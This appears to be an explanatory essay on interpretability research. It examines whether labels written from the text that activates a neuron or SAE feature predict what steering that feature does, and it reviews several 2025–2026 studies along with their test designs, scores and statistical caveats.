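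The 90% figure measures how coherent neurons are, not whether a label predicts what an intervention will do. But one of the essay's examples is relevant to effects. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions, and closer inspection showed that it often detected that "boat" was about to come next. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test. They used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. A second model then estimated each neuron's activations from its description. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with these estimates, they undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only damage that could be undone. This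 test is similar to OpenAI's earlier ablation score and has the same limit. It shows that the descriptions predict strong activations well enough to keep the model working, but a description could do this without mentioning what the neuron does to the output.

Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If the same is true of GPT-2 XL, the recall of 0.50 in the 2023 test may include many activations with almost no influence. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. A single neuron is therefore a smaller part of the computation in a larger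 model, even if its label is accurate.

Other work in 2026 tested effects directly but did not choose neurons by their activation-based labels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find groups of neurons with causal effects. These gradients estimate how much a small change in each neuron would alter the output.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by what they add to the model's internal vector, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong,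 which fits the failure of single-neuron swaps in 2023, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One of their examples shows that a neuron can be interpretable even when its activation-based label fails. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the same word, "John", when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by the activating texts, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects, and its automated description doesn't mention John.

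In the companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they could steer a model's behaviour with selected neurons about as well as with methods that need training. They selected the neurons by combining activating passages, automated descriptions and a readout of each neuron's output, so the result doesn't show how well the descriptions would have worked alone.

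## Matching labels to the text a steered model writes

People who steer a model by a feature's label expect only that the model will write more about the label's topic. This is a looser prediction than the one Huang and colleagues tested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the looser prediction in 2025 on 12,160 features from four language models. They also tested output-based descriptions of the same features, which helps to distinguish bad labels from features whose effects are hard to recognise under any description.

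### The input test and the output test

For the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a label and writes ten sentences, five that should activate the feature and five that should not. Its instructions are to take the label literally, use the label's own words in the first five sentences, and make the other five completely unrelated. The researchers then run all ten sentences through the model that contains the feature and record the feature's highest activation in each. The label passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the other five.

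This test is easy to pass, and easier for neurons than for SAE features. A neuron's activation is almost never zero, so an unrelated label would still pass about half the time. An SAE feature's activation is zero on most text, so an unrelated label would usually produce ten zeros, which counts as a failure. A score of 60% would therefore be poor for neurons but fairly good for SAE features.

In the output test, the researchers give the model three openings, "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:", and let it continue each one for up to 25 tokens while they clamp the feature on every token. They do this at four clamping values, which gives 12 steered texts, and repeat the process for two other features chosen at random. A judge model receives the label and the three sets of texts, and has to pick the set that fits the label. If the label doesn't help, the judge will be right a third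 of the time.

The researchers chose the four values for each feature to reach target KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, averaged over the three openings, in both the positive and negative directions. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features from Gemma 2 2B. The scores were similar, but more of the text was unusable. One feature, described as being about purchases, made the model write "comprar", "buy" and "purchase" over and over.

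The negative values make the judge's task harder. In one published example, a feature was described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With the feature clamped at positive values, the model wrote about an opioid epidemic, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn. At negative values it wrote about two films from the 1990s and the needs of website users, among other things. Only half of the 12 texts related to the description. Most SAE features also never go below zero in a normal run, so the negative half of the test is weak evidence about their ordinary effects.

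### The features and their labels

The researchers randomly sampled 40 features from each layer of each SAE, taking 4,160 from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. Some of these SAEs read the residual stream, and others read the output of a single feed-forward network (MLP). They also sampled 2,560 neurons, 80 per layer, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The activation-based labels for the SAE features came from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o mini had written them. To check these labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new ones for 1,080 features by the same method. The new labels passed the input test about as often as the old ones (48% vs. 46%).

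The Llama neurons had two sets of activation-based labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote one set in the ordinary way. The other set, called MaxAct++ in the paper, came from the research group Transluce, which had written several labels for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score.

GPT-4o mini also wrote the output-based descriptions. It received the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens for vocabulary projection, and the top 20 and bottom 20 for token change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting activating texts for every MLP feature in Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation as vocabulary projection and 390 times as much as token change, even with a small sample of 25,000 passages.

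### What the tests found

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test. "Activation" stands for activation-based labels, "projection" for descriptions from vocabulary projection and "change" for descriptions from token change.

| Features | Input: activation | Input: projection | Input: change | Output: activation | Output: projection | Output: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
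| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAEs | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAEs | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAEs | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAEs | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAEs | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
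| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |
| The same neurons, MaxAct++ labels | 89.8 | – | – | 39.0 | – | – |

The 95% intervals on the output scores range from ±1.9 to ±2.9 points. Each interval is calculated for one method separately, but all the methods describe the same features, so comparing them feature by feature would probably be more precise.

Activation-based labels did best on the input test for every type of feature. Results on the output test were mixed, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the order reverses across all models and feature types. Both output-based methods, vocabulary projection and token change, clearly beat activation-based labels for Gemma's residual features and the Llama neurons. For Gemma's MLP features, only token change was clearly ahead. For Llama's residual features, activation-based labels beat vocabulary projection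 by 7.6 points and tied with token change. All three methods scored within 1.3 points of each other on GPT-2's residual features, and the remaining differences have overlapping intervals.

The results for neurons are the strongest evidence against activation-based labels. Those labels passed the input test 85.6% of the time but scored 36.9% on the output test, only 3.6 points above chance. Vocabulary projection scored 45.8% on the same neurons, so at least some of these neurons had effects that a description could capture.

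Better activation-based labels hardly helped on the output test. The MaxAct++ labels, which had the highest simulation score in an earlier comparison, gained about 4 points on the input test. They gained only 2 on the output test, a difference that could be noise, and still scored well below descriptions written from a list of tokens.

The results across feature types are roughly what one would expect from the weights. Activation-based labels did better on residual features than on MLP features in all three models with SAEs, and they did poorly on neurons. Vocabulary projection improved towards the later layers, where fewer layers remain to alter a feature's direct effect.

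The labels for Llama's residual features, though, had the lowest input score and the highest output score of any group of activation-based labels in the table. They may have named the right topics too loosely to reproduce the exact wording that activates the features. Anyone who used input scores to decide which group of labels to trust for steering would have ranked this one last.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

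An output score of 49.2% doesn't mean that half of the labels were useful, because the judge gets a third of its answers right by guessing. As an illustration, suppose that for a share p of the features the label tells the judge which set to pick, and that the judge guesses at random on the rest. Then

score = p + (1 − p)/3

and therefore

p = (3 × score − 1)/2

For the activation-based labels on Gemma's residual features, p = (3 × 0.492 − 1)/2, or about 24%. For vocabulary projection, the score of 56.5% gives about 35%. For the Llama neurons, the same formula gives 5% for the ordinary labels, 8.5% for the MaxAct++ labels and 19% for vocabulary projection. For the activation-based labels on Llama's residual features, it gives 58%. The correction also increases the uncertainty by half, so the 5% for the ordinary neuron labels could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

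The formula assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses, but real judges can fall between the two. If the label always let the judge rule out one of the two random sets but never choose between the remaining two sets, the judge would score 50%. The formula would then count the labels as informative for 25% of the features, although the judge had not positively identified any of them. A judge can also do worse than chance on some features. If a label about business competition belongs to a feature that makes the model write about war, and one of the random features produces text about companies, the label will lead the judge to the wrong set.

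A label can also count as "informative" without being accurate, because it only has to fit the steered text better than it fits the text from two random features. For example, the label "sport" would probably identify a feature that promotes the names of tennis players if the other two sets of text were about tax law and computer code. The 24% is best read as a rough measure of how much the labels helped on a test that vague labels can pass.

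### Weaknesses of the output test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy and rely on the large sample to average the noise out. Averaging narrows the confidence intervals but doesn't remove the bias caused by the judge's errors. Whenever the judge misses a clear match and picks at random, the score moves towards one third. A noisy judge therefore makes all labels look less informative than they are and shrinks the differences between methods.

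It is not certain which model did the judging, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues named Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first version of their paper, from January 2025, and GPT-4o mini in a later one, but reported the same headline scores in both. The later version also compares the judge with three graduate students, who did the same task for 100 features, half from Gemma 2 2B and half from Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with each of the three students, the judge passed a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators (p = 0.03), with an allowance of 0.15 because a model is cheaper to use. But every description in this comparison came from vocabulary projection, so the judge could still be worse at matching activation-based labels to text than at matching lists of promoted words.

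In another check, six graduate students rated how well descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B captured each feature's inputs and effects. Their ratings mostly agreed with the automated tests. Activation-based labels did better on inputs and vocabulary projection did better on effects, though by less than Gur-Arieh and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many short texts, and report that the judge was better at this than the students. Their explanation is plausible, but the smaller gap could also mean that the automated test exaggerates the advantage of token-based descriptions.

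The test may favor descriptions based on the words a feature promotes. The judge is instructed to look for the set of texts in which the description's literal words or themes come up more often. Vocabulary projection starts from the words that the feature directly promotes, so its descriptions are likely to contain some of them. Token change is even closer to the test, because both clamp the feature and look for the words that become more common. In the published examples, descriptions from vocabulary projection also tend to be longer and to list particular words, such as "days, weeks, weekends, and months", which may give a judge more to match.

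This is fair for someone who wants to steer a model, because if a list of promoted words predicts the steered text better, it is the more useful label. The advantage is also not overwhelming, since activation-based labels kept up on the residual features of Llama and GPT-2. But a description can score higher on this test by listing a few words that the feature makes more frequent, even if it omits when the feature normally becomes active and why the model would need those words there.

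The three openings cover few contexts. A feature that helps the model close brackets in code, or supply a surname after a first name, could have a strong and predictable effect where it normally operates and no recognisable effect after "I think". The test would then count every kind of description of that feature as a failure. Some of the low scores may come from such features, but the test can't show how many.

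The same problem makes the MLP results hard to interpret. On its own, none of the three methods scored above 38.3% on GPT-2's MLP features or 40.3% on Gemma's. Even descriptions written from a feature's own output tokens did this badly, so the steered text may not have contained much to recognise, and a low score for activation-based labels is weak evidence that the labels are wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually, so its features may be harder to steer. This can't be the whole explanation, since they had tuned every feature until it changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount. More likely, the MLP features spread that change over tokens with no common theme, or had to be set to such extreme values that the text no longer reflected their normal effects.

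Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the output-based methods are also sensitive to the explainer's prompt, although none of the alternatives they tried significantly improved the results. With a better prompt, the gap between the two kinds of description might be larger than the table shows.

### FADE's faithfulness score

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each feature description in four ways. Clarity is high if text written from the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if passages that match the description activate the feature more than passages that don't. Purity is high if strong activations occur only on matching passages. Faithfulness measures the feature's effects, without comparing them to those of random features.

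To compute it, the researchers take 50 passages from a corpus and let the model continue each for 30 tokens while they change the feature. They do this at seven settings. For an SAE feature, they multiply its highest recorded activation by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50. GPT-4o mini then rates how clearly each continuation expresses the description. If R₀ is the share of matching continuations with the feature at zero, and R_max is the highest share at any setting, then

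faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

In an invented example, 2% of continuations match the label when the feature is set to zero, and 20% match at the best setting. The score is (0.20 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.18. A score of 1 would mean that every continuation matched at some setting. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a proposal to write labels in a structured language instead of free text, uses the same measure.

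Puri and colleagues compared four kinds of description for SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based labels by Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Activation-based labels from Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Keywords from the activating texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
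| Top ten words from vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The bare list of ten promoted words had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found for residual features in the same model. The three kinds of description based on activating texts all scored 0.21 but differed a good deal on the other measures.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, the two kinds of activation-based label have the same clarity, responsiveness and purity as here but a faithfulness of 0.17, so a difference of 0.04 can come from something other than the labels. Puri and colleagues also ran the steering step only for descriptions that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. Word lists had low clarity, so fewer of them would have qualified. If the averages exclude features whose word lists didn't qualify,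 the 0.29 comes from a smaller and perhaps easier group of features, whose promoted words also happened to describe the inputs.

FADE doesn't match interventions by strength, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the steered text still made sense. Fifty times a feature's highest activation is a very large intervention. If it made the model repeat one word 30 times, the rater could count that as a clear expression of the concept, which would again favour lists of words. The score also misses features that suppress a concept, because most concepts are too rare in ordinary text for there to be much to suppress.

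For neurons, faithfulness was close to zero. The averages in four layers of Gemma 2 2B ranged from 0.009 to 0.025, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for activation-based labels of SAE features in the main comparisons. Chance could account for the neurons' scores, because the formula takes the best of several settings. If 1% of ordinary continuations matched a description and changing the neuron had no effect, the average score with 50 continuations at each setting would still be about 0.02.

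However, the neurons received a weaker intervention. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's current activation, but they set each SAE feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation. At the strongest setting, a neuron at 0.01 would rise only to 0.5, while an SAE feature with a maximum of 10 would rise to 500, even if it had been inactive. So the gap between neurons and SAE features may reflect intervention strength more than differences in the labels. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is better evidence on neurons because it matched the intervention strength.

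FADE tested two changes to the explainer's prompt that raised the labels' clarity but not their faithfulness. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Showing it 50 activating sentences instead of five raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 and left faithfulness at 0.17. The choice of explainer affected faithfulness only when the model was very small. Labels by Llama 3.2 1B had a faithfulness of 0.10, while those by Llama 3.1 8B and the much stronger GPT-4o both had 0.17. Labels from activating texts therefore carry some information about effects, since bad ones do worse, but past a modest level of quality, extra effort improved only how well the labels described the inputs.

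The MaxAct++ labels showed much the same pattern, which may be partly due to the explainer's instructions. Puri and colleagues told the explainer not to rely on words after the active token, because those words can't have caused the activation. That is sensible for describing what activates a feature, but it also steers the explainer away from the text most likely to show what the feature promotes, such as the word "war" after "bidding".

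## How often labels and effects disagree across thousands of features

Between 48.7% and 63.1% of the ordinary activation-based labels that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested on Llama neurons were right about inputs but wrong about effects. The exact share would show how often labels mislead people, but it can't be calculated from the published averages, which cover the input and output tests separately. In those averages, 85.6% of the labels passed the input test and 63.1% failed the output test. The two figures add up to 148.7%, so at least 48.7% of the labels must have done both, and the share can't be higher than the 63.1% that failed the output test.

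The same calculation is much less informative for SAE features, giving a range of 7% to 51% for Gemma's residual features and 0% to 28% for Llama's. A label can also fail the output test without being wrong, since the judge is noisy, and guessing alone passes a third of the time. Other studies have measured the gap between labels and effects differently, and some of their figures resemble the missing rate.

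### A hundred features sorted by hand

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. They sorted the features by how each one's activation-based label related to its description from vocabulary projection.

In 41 cases, the descriptions were similar. In 23, they covered different aspects of the feature and together described it more fully. This group includes the feature with a label about political events, which promotes days, weeks and months. In another 23, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating texts did. In the remaining 13, the researchers saw no clear relation. One of those features has a label about notable locations, organisations or events, but it promotes tokens about self-reflection and purpose.

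The share of labels that disagree with effects depends on what someone wants from a label. It is 13% if only unrelated descriptions count. Adding the group that includes the "political events" label raises it to 36%, and someone who steered with that label would probably be just as disappointed. Adding features whose promoted concept is merely broader than the label raises it to 59%, but this seems too strict, because a label about one kind of bird would still be a decent guide to a feature that promotes words about birds in general. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 100 features. The 13%, for example, is compatible with a true share of roughly 8% to 21%.

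These percentages don't apply to features in general, because the researchers considered only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test. In some groups, only a small minority did. Among Gemma's MLP features, 20.9% of the descriptions from vocabulary projection passed the input test and 37.2% passed the output test. If the two results were independent, about 8% would pass both. This selection probably makes agreement look more common than it is, since a label unrelated to its feature's effects should usually fail the output test.

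It is odd, then, that 13 pairs of unrelated descriptions passed. Some of these features may have two real effects, one of which works through later layers and so doesn't show up in the projection. A simpler explanation for at least some of them is that the judge guessed correctly by chance.

### Scoring descriptions of effects

Paulo and colleagues suspected that some features get poor activation-based labels because their effects are easier to describe than their inputs. To test this, they wrote a second description of each feature based on its effects, and scored it with a method they call intervention scoring:

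S = average log p(z | steered text) − average log p(z | normal text)

Here z is the description, and p is the probability that a scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigns to z as the continuation of a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". If the log-probability of "numbers" is −7 after normal text and −4 after steered text, the score is 3, which means steering made the description about 20 times as likely.

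For each feature, the researchers sampled 40 passages in which it activates, spread evenly over five bands of activation strength, and cut each passage off at the first active token. The explainer, also Llama 3.1 8B, received ten of these passages along with the tokens whose probability increased most when the feature was raised. For scoring, the model continued each of the other 30 passages for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with a constant added to the feature.

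Testing each feature in text where it activates avoids a weakness of the output test, which steers every feature after the same three openings. A feature that helps to close brackets is tested in text where brackets need closing. The drawback is that the normal continuations may already show the effect. Where the "reputation" feature activates, for example, the model will sometimes write a word about reputation without any steering, and S measures only the increase.

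Paulo and colleagues measured the strength of each intervention by KL divergence, averaged over the prompts:

σ = average D_KL(normal ‖ steered)

They adjusted the constant for each feature until σ was within 10% of a target. They compared features only at the same target, because almost any feature looks interpretable when the intervention is strong enough.

They also compared the score with two baselines. In the first, they shuffled the descriptions so that each feature had another feature's description. In the second, they replaced the trained SAE with one whose 131,072 directions were random. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both baselines, and their advantage over the random directions grew with the strength of the intervention. The explainer couldn't describe the effects of random directions well, even in late layers. The score therefore seems to measure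 a real property of trained features, and the descriptions carry information specific to each feature.

At layer 32 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of the activation-based labels, so features with worse labels had, on average, effects that were slightly easier to describe. The researchers give no coefficient. There was little correlation in early layers, because almost every feature there had a low intervention score. There was also little in the last layer, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

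Fuzzing scores the label written from activating texts, while intervention scoring evaluates a separate description written from promoted tokens. Nobody in this experiment used the activation-based label to predict an effect, so the scores don't show that good labels are bad at predicting effects.

Two invented features show why this matters. One activates on semicolons in computer code. Its label is precise and scores 0.95 on fuzzing, but raising the feature spreads small changes over many unrelated tokens, so its intervention score is close to zero. The other is similar to the "reputation" feature. Its label, "passages judging people or businesses", scores only 0.6 on fuzzing because many such passages don't activate it. Raising it produces words about reputation, so its intervention score is high. Across these two features, fuzzing and intervention scores are negatively correlated. Yet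 the vague label describes its feature's effect fairly well, and the precise label can't be shown to predict the wrong effect because its feature has no describable effect.

z can be any description, so one could easily test the activation-based label directly by putting it into the formula and checking whether steering makes it more likely. The current result is good evidence that fuzzing scores don't identify the features with clear effects, at least in this layer. But this conclusion depends on a small explainer model, which may have missed patterns that a better one would have found.

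Later work has sometimes overinterpreted the correlation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite it as evidence that explanations written from activating texts have a weak negative correlation with a feature's causal role. Their own experiments directly compare the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes, without using written descriptions of either.

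### Activating tokens and promoted tokens

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, a total of 6,800. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the feature's top 20 tokens under vocabulary projection.

For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, and noted the most active token in each. If T is the set of those tokens, then

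input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and then ran it again with a large amount added to the feature, ten times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. In each run, they found the token in ℓ that the model ranked highest as the next token, and computed

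P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P in the steered run minus P in the normal run.

The rank hardly affects the result of this formula. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability, and a token ranked much lower almost always has a negligible probability. After a neutral prompt, the output score is therefore close to the probability that strong steering gives to the most likely token in ℓ.

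One example is a feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B whose top projected tokens are forms of the word "hair". Its output score is 0.81, so under strong steering the model gives about an 81% chance that a form of "hair" comes next after "In my experience,". With gentler steering, the model writes a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. The feature's input score is zero, so none of its most active tokens were forms of "hair".

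A feature in layer 8 has nearly the opposite scores, 0.82 for input and 0.000005 for output. Its input score is high because it activates on the word "primary" and its projected tokens are forms of that word. Moderate steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Even the features that scored high on both usually promoted something other than the word that activated them. For example, one in layer 18 activates on "contact", but steering with it fills the text with "lenses".

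Part of this pattern follows from how language works, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a feature's inputs and effects differ. A feature scores high on both measures only if it activates on a word and then makes the same word likely to come next, and writers seldom use a word twice in a row. A feature that helps the model predict "hair" is more useful on the word before "hair" than on "hair" itself. Because the input score is based only on the active tokens and not the text around them, this feature would get an input score of zero even if all its activating passages were about hairdressers. In that case, a label about hairdressing would predict its effect quite well.

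A low output score can mislead in a similar way, because it shows only that strong steering did not make any of the 20 projected tokens likely. The "primary" feature has a recognisable effect, which is to make "school" more likely, and a label such as "the word primary" gives a fair clue to it. The score misses this effect because "school" is not among the tokens that the feature's direction most closely resembles.

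Arad and colleagues also report that a minimum output score of 0.01 removes about 60% of features. For these features, the most likely projected token had less than about a 1% chance of coming next after one prompt and one very strong intervention. The score doesn't use written labels, so the 60% is not the share of features that fail to do what their labels suggest. The figure also depends on which layers the features come from. The researchers sampled every layer equally, and output scores are close to zero throughout the first half of the model. A sample of late layers alone would probably lose far fewer features to the same cut-off.

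The cut-off helps find features that steer well. Without it, a steered text of up to 20 tokens contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 projected tokens. Removing features with output scores below 0.01 raised this by about 0.4, and removing those below 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The check is somewhat circular, because the output score and the token count use the same 20 projected tokens. Selecting by output score also improved steering towards written concepts, although Jørgensen and Hansen found that their own selection method worked nearly as well without it.

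### Comparing whole SAEs

Someone choosing an SAE for steering might compare average label scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this approach on 90 SAEs. They trained the SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five SAE designs and six sparsity levels for each model.

The interpretability score of an SAE is the average accuracy with which a language model, given the label of a feature, predicts which passages activate it. This is close to detection. For the steering score, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 labelled features from each SAE and raised them while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge then rated each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the label (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean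 of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A text that expresses its label weakly but is otherwise perfect scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and one that doesn't express its label at all scores zero, however fluent it is. This measure compares an activation-based label with an effect, which the scores of Paulo and colleagues and Arad and colleagues do not. The average was only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. The smallest possible score above zero is 1, so if the researchers applied the formula to each text separately, at most about one text in six scored above zero on all three criteria.

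Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.298 between the SAEs' label scores and their steering scores, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The calculation checks, for each of the 4,005 possible pairs of SAEs, whether the SAE with the better labels also steers better. If we ignore ties, τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so 0.298 corresponds to agreement in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Choosing the SAE with better labels would therefore be somewhat better than choosing at random, but it would still select the worse SAE for steering in about 35% of pairs.

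Part of this association may come from sparsity. τ was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520. The average τ within groups of equal sparsity was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Each group had only 15 SAEs, so the figures for individual groups are rough.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether the association would be stronger among features that actually move the model's output. They selected features by a measure called Δ token confidence. In the version they used, it is

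ΔC = −log p(top token, steered) + log p(top token, normal)

If raising a feature increases the probability of the model's top choice from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is about −1.1. A large positive or negative value means the feature makes the model much less or much more certain about the next token. ΔC does not depend on which tokens are involved or whether they fit the feature's label. For each SAE, the researchers ranked features by the size of ΔC, tried steering with several subsets and kept the best one.

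Average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40, but their correlation with interpretability fell to τ = 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability cannot predict which SAEs steer better when one focuses on the most useful features.

The drop is weaker evidence than it appears. The interpretability score still covers the whole SAE, while the new steering score covers only the selected features, so the comparison would not show whether those features had better or worse labels than the rest. Keeping the best of several subsets also favours those that scored well by chance, which adds noise to the steering scores and pulls any correlation towards zero. The two intervals overlap, so the data don't rule out a modest association both before and after selection.

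In their October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement from selecting features, and found τ = −0.069. This figure could be negative even if interpretability helped steering both before and after selection, because an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. The 2026 version correlates interpretability with the steering score itself, which is a fairer comparison with the original 0.298.

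The paper's headline claim is that its selection method beats output scores by 52.52%. That figure matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over no selection. The advantage based on each model's average steering scores is smaller, at 41% for Gemma 2 2B, 37% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma 2 9B.

The larger limitation is that the comparison is between whole SAEs, so we can't infer from a weak correlation how often individual labels are wrong. Within each SAE, the features with the best labels could steer far better than the rest, and τ would still be zero if every SAE had a similar mix of good and bad features. Conversely, a better training method might improve labels and steering together, producing a strong correlation between SAEs even if label quality didn't predict which features steer well within any one of them.

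### High label scores in untrained models

If label scores reflected what features do for a model, they should fall sharply in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on versions with random weights. One version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the matrices that handle input and output tokens.

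Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions were similar. In the smallest, the trained version scored clearly higher, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

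Features in a random model may get good labels because random layers scramble a token's vector in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore still learn a feature that activates on "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" scores high because it is accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to activate on just one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

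As a random baseline, Paulo and colleagues used an untrained SAE on a trained model. The labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE. The comparison with untrained language models is loose because the models and methods differ, but good labels seem to require a trained SAE and not a trained language model.

Heap and colleagues did not steer or remove any features, so their study doesn't measure how often labels and effects disagree. Raising a "Tuesday" feature in a random model would change the logits, but there is no reason to expect the promoted tokens to relate to Tuesdays, because the model has not learned what follows the word. The result supports the narrower claim that a high average label score isn't evidence that the model uses its features in any sensible way. The researchers stress that SAEs may still capture things in trained models that are absent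 from random ones.

### Why there is no single rate

These results measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully combined into one percentage. The 13% from the hand-sorted features and the 60% from Arad and colleagues both describe SAE features in Gemma 2 models. But the 13% is based on pairs of written descriptions that had already passed two tests, while the 60% is the share of features whose projected tokens stayed unlikely after a strong push.

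Even within one study, the disagreement rate depends on choices that have little to do with the labels. Sampling more early layers would increase the share of features with no direct effect on the output. A looser definition of agreement lowers disagreement among the hand-sorted features from 59% to 13%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices in the labelling pipeline are the main source of variance in label scores. A label that counts as accurate under one pipeline may not under another, so the choice of pipeline also changes how many "accurate" labels can be checked against effects.

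The limits for the Llama neurons come closest to a true rate of disagreement, because the same label was tested on both inputs and effects. But they apply only to one model's neurons and one way of writing labels, and they depend on a noisy judge.

| Source | What one case is | What the figure compares | Result | Why it is not a general rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, both tests | A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | The same label's results on inputs and on effects | 49% to 63% passed on inputs and failed on effects | Noisy judge; ranges for SAE features are much wider |
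| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, hand sort | An SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B | Activation-based label and description of promoted tokens | 41% similar, 23% complementary, 23% broader, 13% unrelated | Includes only descriptions that passed both tests |
| Paulo and colleagues | An SAE feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing score of one description and intervention score of another | Slight negative correlation | Never uses the activation-based label to predict the effect |
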